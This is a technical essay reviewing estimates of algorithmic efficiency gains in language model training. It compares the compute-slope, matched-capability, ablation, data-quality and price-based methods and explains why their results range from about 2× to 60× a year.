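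The three LLaMA families are too small to show whether slopes are getting steeper. The newest family has the flattest slope, but we could easily miss a difference of 0.02 in a family of four models. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how capability rises over time at several fixed compute budgets, but they had too few frontier models at widely different scales.

Other researchers already rely on the assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how far AI research could speed itself up, which requires an estimate of how much capability a gain in efficiency adds. It uses Epoch AI's estimate for compute, about 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute, and treats a doubling of efficiency as equal to a doubling of compute. The paper warns that this works only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on scale, and lists efficiency estimates at several scales as the ideal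 new data.

Its slope of 6.5 ECI points is also steep. One unit in the Rosetta Stone paper equals about 24 ECI points, so the family average of 0.168 is only about 4 points. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability with a slope of 6.5, but 2.8 with a slope of 4. Part of the difference between the slopes may come from the rough conversion between the scales, but a steep slope makes every improvement in methods look more powerful in a model of this kind.

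### Dividing the same pace in different ways

Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and training compute grows 5× a year. Compute then contributes k × ln 5 units, and everything else contributes the rest. The efficiency gain follows from a short formula:

annual efficiency gain = exp(pace/k) ÷ yearly growth of compute

With a k of 0.168, compute contributes 0.27 units, or 49% of the total. Dividing the remaining 0.28 units by k gives 1.66, and exp(1.66) is about 5×. This is slightly below the published 6× because the paper's rise in b leaves only 0.253 units for compute, which implies that compute grew about 4.5× a year.

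| | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.22 | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (units a year) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Units from compute | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Units from everything else | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Compute's share | 35% | 49% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Halving time of the compute needed | 2.8 months | 5.0 months | 9.3 months | 3.3 |
| Annual efficiency gain | 20× | 5× | 2.4× | 8.0 |
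| Growth of effective compute | 98× | 26× | 12× | 8.0 |

The pace of progress stays the same, but compute's share of it ranges from about a third to nearly two thirds, so on this evidence either compute or everything else could be the larger cause. With the slope of 6.5 ECI points, compute's share would be about 80% and the efficiency gain only 1.5×.

If compute grew only 1.55× a year, roughly the rate for the best-performing models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compute's share of progress at the middle slope would fall from 49% to 13%, and the gain would rise to 17×.

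### How much of the uncertainty comes from the units

The last column of the table shows the same disagreement about k as a factor of 1.8, 3.3 or 8, depending on the unit. The exponential produces the largest factor, as it did in the accounting model's invented example.

The efficiency gain looks just as sensitive to error in the pace, which has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. With k held at 0.168 and compute growth at 5×, the low end gives an efficiency gain of 2.9× and the high end gives 11×. An error of about 20% in the pace therefore changes the efficiency gain by a factor of about two in either direction.

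The comparison is fairer when both quantities are in capability units. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year if training compute were held fixed. That range is 0.4 units wide, compared with 0.22 for the pace. Attribution is still less certain, but its range is only about twice as wide, a much smaller difference than the range of 1× to 50× suggests. This comparison also slightly overstates the difference, because the range of 0.1 to 0.5 combines intervals from several families, while the pace has a single interval.

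The change of units also affects which source of error seems most important. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to k, which is right for the efficiency gain, since switching families changes it from 4× to 20×. In capability units, switching families changes the yearly rise in b only from 0.26 to about 0.37 (0.40 as published), while the interval within the LLaMA family alone runs from 0.12 to 0.48. Most of the uncertainty in these units therefore comes from the scatter of the frontier models around their trend, which a perfect estimate of k would not remove.

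Even so, 0.1 to 0.5 units is a wide range when the whole pace is 0.55. Factors other than training compute could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of the progress to about nine tenths of it. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, progress could fall to less than a fifth of its current pace or barely slow down. A developer trying to match an older model with less compute needs to know the efficiency gain itself, and the exponential adds to that developer's uncertainty. After two years, a gain of 4× a year would cut the compute required to 1/16, and a gain of 20× a year would cut it to 1/400.

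## Comparing models of equal capability across dates

Estimates based on model families depend on a compute slope that researchers have measured in only a handful of models. A more direct method doesn't need this slope. Researchers pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fit a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. This measures catch-up progress, because every model after the first matches a level that an earlier model had already reached.

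### One capability level, step by step

These models from Epoch AI's data all scored at least 147 on its capability index, and each used less compute than the one before:

| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

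The compute requirement fell 86-fold in under seven months. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of each compute figure against release date falls by about three powers of ten a year, which is an annual efficiency gain of about 1,100×.

This number depends heavily on which models are included. Without Grok 4, the other two models give 170×. Grok 4 and GPT-5 alone, released 29 days apart, give more than 100 billion×. Ho and colleagues warn about this pair in the Rosetta Stone paper. They estimate that GPT-5, released a month later, used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which naively annualizes to a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million×. The gap arose because two companies used very different amounts of compute on models of similar capability, not because methods improved that much in a month.

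The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025, before any of these models, but has no compute estimate. If it used less compute than Grok 4, the line should start earlier and lower, and fall more gently. Epoch AI also gives the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 the lowest of its three confidence ratings.

The result also depends on the exact capability level chosen. If the level is 145.5 points instead of 147, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B qualifies, having used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It came out 16 days after Grok 4 and used about a hundredth as much compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reached the same level in November 2025, used only 12% less compute than Qwen3-235B. Nearly all the measured progress at that level therefore happened in the 16 days between Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B.

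### The MIRI estimate

Repeating the calculation at many capability levels can reduce this fragility. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* does this. Aaron Scher wrote the study in December 2025 for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and the main analysis leaves out those with speculative compute estimates, such as Grok 4.

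| Index level | Months covered | Models on the line | Annual efficiency gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 28 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 28 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 12 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 8 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 7 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

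Scher chose the weights by judgment. He gave no weight to the highest levels, where only two models define each line, and less weight to the lowest ones. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the starting model for every level up to 20 because the weaker models that probably reached the lowest levels earlier lack a score or a compute estimate.

The weighted mean is 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, and the median is 16×. These rates correspond to halving times of about two and three months. Scher averaged the logarithms of the gains. A plain average of the gains would be about 2,500×, nearly all of it from level 45.

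Even in logarithms, level 45 accounts for much of the gap between the two results. It has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the weighted mean, which falls to 25× without it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that level is, and it barely changes if only the nine levels with nonzero weight are counted. The range of 16× to 60× therefore comes from two ways of summarising the same lines and isn't a margin of error. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

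Like the family-based estimates that follow the most efficient models, this method tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. If ten models used the same amount of compute, and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, the lowest estimate would typically be nearly nine times too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a few models had wrong compute figures in the database. He corrected the errors he found, but smaller ones are harder to spot.

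### Wasteful starting points

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a few compute-heavy models were driving the result. Many researchers think Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the next one to match it looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the starting model for level 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute.

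Scher replied that the high rates don't depend on these models. Levels 30, 35 and 40 include neither and still give 16× to 26×. Without Grok 3, level 45 still gives about 3,000×. When he removed both models from the whole analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the drop in the mean was large. He called 16× to 26× reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls.

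Shah's broader criticism, that the results vary enormously between levels, is harder to answer. They ranged from 1.2× to 19,000× when Scher used only the most certain compute estimates. Scher agrees that this range is too wide to be confident in any particular number, but argues that most of the results are still well above the 3× a year he had previously believed.

The short periods are another reason for caution. The lines for levels 30, 35 and 40 fall by a factor of only six to eight over eight or nine months, and converting this to a yearly rate makes the factor larger. A one-time improvement can therefore greatly raise the yearly rate. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. If a gain of that size fell entirely within the period for level 30, it would by itself produce a rate of 26× a year.

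Reasoning also shifts some compute from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model scored higher with an eleventh of the training compute, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 47× a year. But it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, and Scher estimates that running them cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The two models were about equally good before post-training, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the reduction in training compute.

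Scher and Shah also made forecasts, which differed less than their arguments did. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the most efficient model to reach 65 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. The deadline has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so a fair check would need new models' scores on the old version.

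### The same check in the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues had already tried the direct method on their own capability scale. They grouped models into bands 0.3 units wide and, within each band, tracked the first model and each later one that used less compute than any before it. Ten bands had enough models to fit a line. The annual efficiency gains were 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×, with a median of 10×.

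They consider this method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix. The 300× and 400× figures come from overlapping bands, so they rest partly on the same evidence. Models in the same band can also have real differences in capability. With the paper's average compute slope of 0.168, a model at the top of a band would need about six times as much compute as one at the bottom trained with the same methods.

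Scher thinks the paper should have given these results more prominence, because its main method takes the compute slope from only 12 models. The direct method uses more models, but each line depends on a few of them. The two studies also differ on where progress is fastest. Ho and colleagues found only 2× a year in their two highest bands, while Scher's steepest line is near the top of his range. Neither study is good evidence that efficiency improves faster, or more slowly, at higher levels of capability.

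Ho and colleagues also held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose. Across 19 compute budgets, the rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. At the same compute slope, 0.4 units a year corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 11×, close to the median of 10× from the bands. This agreement is only modest support because both methods use the same data, but it suggests that the central estimates are more trustworthy than the extremes.

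Comparing models released further apart gives lower rates. In his essay, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Ho calculates from this that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year.

### Why catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier

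Efficiency at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods give the most capable models for a given growth in compute. Researchers can't observe this directly. The historical record does show catch-up progress, but developers who are catching up have advantages that the leaders lack.

Developers who match an earlier model already know what is possible and roughly how to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its very rough figure for o1.

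Followers can also distil stronger models, and how much this reduces the compute they need depends on the benchmark. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, going from 32 billion parameters to 1.5 billion lowered the score on the MATH benchmark from 94% to 84%, but nearly halved the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills.

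Such a saving happens only once, so its effect on the yearly rate depends on how long a period the line covers. If later models benefit from a fivefold saving that the first model didn't have, the annual efficiency gain overstates the improvement in methods by a factor of five over one year, but only by a factor of 1.4 over five years. A wasteful first model distorts the rate in the same way. This may partly explain why comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a much lower rate than Scher's short lines.

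Models with equal scores may also differ in what they can do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After accounting for model size, accuracy didn't rise over time. It would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year if recall had improved as fast as performance on reasoning benchmarks. A small new model that matches a large old one on a reasoning-heavy index may therefore recall far fewer facts, and the compute saving applies only to the skills that the index tests.

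### Which estimate to use

*The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments could restrain dangerous AI by monitoring training runs above a compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold has to come down, and eventually developers could train dangerous models on hardware too small to monitor. The paper cites estimates that efficiency improves by 3× to 60× a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now.

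The two ends of that range measure different things. The 3× comes from a regression on models up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, while the 60× is Scher's weighted mean for catch-up. Catch-up matters for a threshold, and distillation should count because a developer trying to stay below the threshold could use it. Shah, despite his criticism, also thinks 3× is too low for this purpose. Scher's median of 16× is a better starting point than 60×, which depends heavily on a single level. But compounding either rate over many years assumes that followers can repeat their one-time savings.

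The rise in capability at a fixed budget is more relevant to estimating how fast the frontier would advance without more training compute. Ho and colleagues' direct check gives 0.4 units a year, and their model families give about 0.3, from a range of 1× to 50× in efficiency. Either figure applies only if methods would keep improving as they did while compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, capability would eventually level off if compute stopped growing, however fast developers had been catching up with older models.

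## Controlled experiments on individual innovations

Any two models released by companies differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which change made the newer one more efficient. In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. They can afford to do this only with small models, so whether the results hold for larger training runs depends on how each innovation's effect changes with scale.

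### What ablations found

In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a model, or replace it with an older version, and retrain the model. They then compare how much compute the complete and ablated models need to reach the same loss. If the complete model needs 1.00 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the ablated model needs 1.17 × 10¹⁵, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.17×.

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 regression implied for 2012–2023. They trained versions of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each version, because a rate that suits one can make another perform worse.

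| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (the rule for updating parameters) | 1.87× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

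Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times expected from the separate results. Replacing one component also breaks its fit with the others, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

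The full change from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, to a modern transformer gave a 6.3× gain at this scale. For innovations they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, at about 2×. Most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They estimate that all the untested innovations together contribute less than 10×, for a total of under 100×. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

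### Innovations that gain more as compute grows

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. In a later revision of the paper, these formulas describe the results, with C as training compute:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. With both axes logarithmic, the rest of the loss falls along a straight line for each type. In this sketch, T marks the transformer and L the LSTM:

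```
Loss above 1.9
4.0 |  L
3.2 |  T   L   L
2.5 |      T   T   L
2.0 |              T   L   L
1.6 |                  T       L
1.3 |                      T       L   L
1.0 |                          T
0.8 |                              T
0.6 |                                  T
    +-------------------------------------
       15  16  17  18  19  20  21  22  23
       Training compute (power of ten, FLOP)
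```

The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the lines, and it widens as the loss falls because the transformer's line is steeper. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper line for transformers.

The second innovation of this kind is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most additional compute on larger models. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, found that size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate from published scaling laws that the gain from this correction is only about 1.2× for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.4× at 10²² and 7× at 10²³. They did not run a new experiment to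 obtain these figures.

The other innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested gave nearly the same gain at every scale. The exponent was 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one, which they treat as almost no difference. Extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, however, the two fitted lines imply that the newer components together reduce the compute required by a factor of 2, compared with the factor of 1.33 measured in the small runs.

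Extrapolating all these results to 2023 levels of compute gave a total gain of 6,930×, or 2.2× a year since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues kept this figure in the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 and attributed close to 90% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to innovations whose gains depend on scale. The later revision lowers the total to 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, either figure accounts for most of the 22,000×, but only because it includes gains extrapolated to sizes at which nobody has trained the LSTM.

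*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, had reached a similar conclusion. Josephson and his colleagues surveyed the literature and tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5× gain, though FlashAttention mainly speeds up training without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training gain at this size. According to the preprint behind the post, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the innovations that need large amounts of compute did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse.

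Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to innovations that need large amounts of compute, mainly the transformer, which he credits with a gain of 10–50× or more at scale. But he tested only one model size, so he sorted the innovations partly by whether they appeared mainly in large models. He also counts an innovation as independent of compute if it already helps small models, even if the benefit grows at larger scale. The transformer would be independent of compute by that rule, because it gave a 6.3× gain in the small runs of Gundlach and colleagues.

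### How one change can look like steady progress

Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers at 10¹⁸ FLOP and never changes methods again. Compute then grows 4.2× a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The two formulas give these results:

| Years after the switch | Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss with the same compute | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
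| 0 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 4.37 | 91× |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.30 | 3.94 | 280× |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.97 | 3.58 | 840× |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2,600× |

Without any new inventions after the switch, efficiency still improves by 1.75× every year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't improve at all relative to the first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary transformers.

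These yearly gains would end as soon as compute stopped growing. Using the paper's original figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) reports that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold with training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a developer who already had transformers in 2017 and stayed at that scale would have gained very little.

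### Why there may be no single correct share

When a new method changes the slope of the scaling curve, the division between compute and methods depends on which method serves as the reference. A transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute as an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷. An LSTM would need 1,330 times as much compute as the transformer to match it, so with the LSTM as the reference, methods account for 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

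If the transformer is the reference instead, it could match the old LSTM with a fourteenth of the compute, so effective compute grew 14 × 10,000-fold and methods account for only 22%. The two calculations use the same losses but give different results because part of the improvement required both the new method and the added compute, and each calculation assigns that part to a different cause. A Shapley division would split it equally and give methods 33%, but the equal split is a convention that no additional data could show to be right.

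The gain at a single scale also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP, but a transformer would need about 1/650 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP. The published totals use the first comparison, which gives the larger gain.

The choice of reference is usually clearer for practical questions. Today's methods are the right reference for estimating what would happen if compute stopped growing, because no developer would go back to LSTMs. The same difficulty affects estimates based on the compute slope k if better methods change k.

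### What this means for the regressions

Based on this work, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks the regression's eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of its methodology (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). A reader objected that the historical data include models of different sizes from the same period, so a regression should in principle find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute.

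An invented dataset shows how both could be right. In it, developers train two models a year for eight years, one with 100 times as much compute as the other, and both compute budgets grow fourfold a year. The first pair uses 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. All the models are LSTMs for the first four years and transformers for the next four, and their losses fall exactly on the two lines above. A regression with a single compute slope gives an efficiency gain of 2.4× a year, or a halving time of 9.5 months. The same regression gives no gain when applied only to the four years of transformers.

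The result for all eight years is close to the 2024 study's estimate, although the invented data contain only one innovation. This shows that scale dependence could produce such a number, but not that it did. Adding a separate term for transformers to the analysis of the invented data removes the yearly gain. Ho's 2024 study included such a term and estimated the transformer's advantage at 7.2×, with an upper limit of 46×. Gundlach and colleagues' lines imply an advantage of 64× to 3,200× over the range of compute used by most models in Ho's study. The yearly trend in the regression may have absorbed part of the transformer's advantage, but the two kinds of evidence don't yet agree well.

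The regressions can still describe how much more efficient 2023 models were than 2012 models. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly researchers find new methods, or of how much progress would continue without more compute. They may also be wrong about small models, because they are fitted with a single rate of efficiency improvement for every scale.

### Byrnes's accounting and Ho's response

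Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for everything else. These are rough guesses, and Byrnes stresses that he isn't an expert. A commenter estimated the gain from Muon, a newer optimiser, at about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that his paper covers innovations only up to mid-2023, so it leaves out Muon, reinforcement learning and recent methods for handling long texts.

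Byrnes also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was worth about 4× a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would amount to 16,000×. Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. For example, a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because more chips are harder to keep busy. Its engineers then raise utilisation back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, the same improvement is also counted as growth in compute. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate rather than a seven-year average.

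Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Only the total was observed, and he chose the four factors to show that his account could fit it. On his figures, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year.

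In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence partly explains his own earlier result. But he is wary of relying on the paper by Gundlach and colleagues alone, because it extrapolates from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. Its rate of 2.2× a year is also far below his own guess of 10×. Ho thinks better data explains part of this gap, but he isn't convinced that better data and scale dependence together explain all of it.

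### How much comes from better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Millidge considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to larger datasets that are much closer to benchmark tasks and include synthetic mathematics and code. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes testing this explanation by training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

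A year later, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reported a similar experiment. The researchers combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

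The separate gains multiply to 44×, but efficiency measured jointly improved 1.57× a year, or only 15× over six years. As in the ablations, combining the separate gains overstates the total improvement. Other benchmarks could also change the balance. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests contain mostly ordinary English questions. They might have scored better on tests of programming or law.

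The researchers think data quality may matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on the same material more times. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it was best not to filter at all.

However, larger experiments suggest that the choice of data continues to matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with one dataset, 57.0 with another and 53.2 with a third. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change that the paper studies. The runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, thousands of times more than the largest runs in the experiment on Patel's site. But all three datasets are recent,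 so the results don't show how fast data has improved.

Scale dependence is a more natural explanation than better data for the regression's 22,000× figure. That figure comes from how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps little with that. Better data is the more natural explanation for much of the gap between the regression and the newer, faster estimates, such as the 6× a year from model families and the 16× from matched models. Those estimates use benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on suitable examples.

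### Where small experiments can mislead

The long extrapolation is the largest source of error in Gundlach and colleagues' work. If they change the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The fitted exponents have margins of error of 0.001 or less, but these exclude the effects of poor settings.

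Training settings can matter as much as the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, as earlier researchers had recommended. Turning dropout off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on their line relating LSTM loss to compute, achieving the same improvement with compute alone would take about eight times as much, which is more than the transformer's entire advantage at the smallest scale. There may be other such settings that they didn't find, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.

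Other omissions probably make methods look less important than they are. The models in these experiments read only 128 tokens at a time, so the tests can't measure how much better newer methods handle long texts. Some innovations keep large training runs from failing but have almost no effect on small ones. The 2× for mixture-of-experts may also be too low. Forethought cites estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, from two studies that each found that the gain grows with compute.

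Reinforcement learning is harder still to test at small scale, because a model has to solve some problems before rewards can improve it. Reinforcement learning contributed much of the recent progress, but no experiment has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with model size.

The claim about LSTMs would be easier to check. At 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted lines predict a loss of 3.46 for an LSTM and 2.86 for a transformer. A transformer run of that size takes about 700 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. An LSTM run would take much longer because LSTMs process tokens one after another. Finding good settings would also require many more runs. But a well-tuned LSTM trained with only 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP would still show whether the lines keep diverging beyond the range of the original experiments.

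## Evidence from the price of a fixed capability

Prices can be used to estimate efficiency without compute records or new training runs. AI companies publish what they charge per token, and evaluators record how many tokens a model uses on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the price of reaching a particular score. That price has fallen very fast, but it reflects the cost of running a finished model, which can change for different reasons than the cost of training one.

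### From a falling price to an algorithmic gain

The price of running a benchmark has three components:

price = operations needed × hardware cost per operation × markup

The markup is the ratio of the price to the hardware cost. Yearly changes multiply in the same way:

fall in price = algorithmic gain × hardware gain × fall in markup

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, use this to estimate the algorithmic gain. Hans Gundlach also led the study of LSTMs and transformers. They took the lowest token prices on archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's benchmark scores and token counts. They then regressed the logarithm of the price on the date and the logit of the score. The main analysis excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model. They found that the price of a given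 score fell by roughly 5 to 10× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues take two further steps to isolate the algorithmic gain. They repeat the regression with only open-weight models to remove changes in markups, since anyone can host these models and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divide the result by the yearly improvement in hardware, which they take to be 1.43×.

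| Step | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the price-performance frontier | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models on the frontier | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| After dividing by hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| The same, but with all open models | 0.85× (0.4–1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6×) |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The headline figure of about 3× a year comes from the third row. A third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had too few open models for this calculation.

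### Testing each step

The estimate depends most on which models are included. Including all open models, rather than only those on the frontier, lowers the gain on GPQA Diamond from 3.2× to 0.85×, which would mean that the same score took more computation each year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many models are built for other purposes, such as speed, and that cost-conscious buyers ignore them. That is a good reason to follow the frontier, but doing so also steepens the trend, because it removes new models that are expensive for their score and keeps the earliest ones, which have no predecessors in the data to beat them. Gundlach and colleagues also count price cuts on existing models but not price increases, which usually happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. This steepens the trend further.

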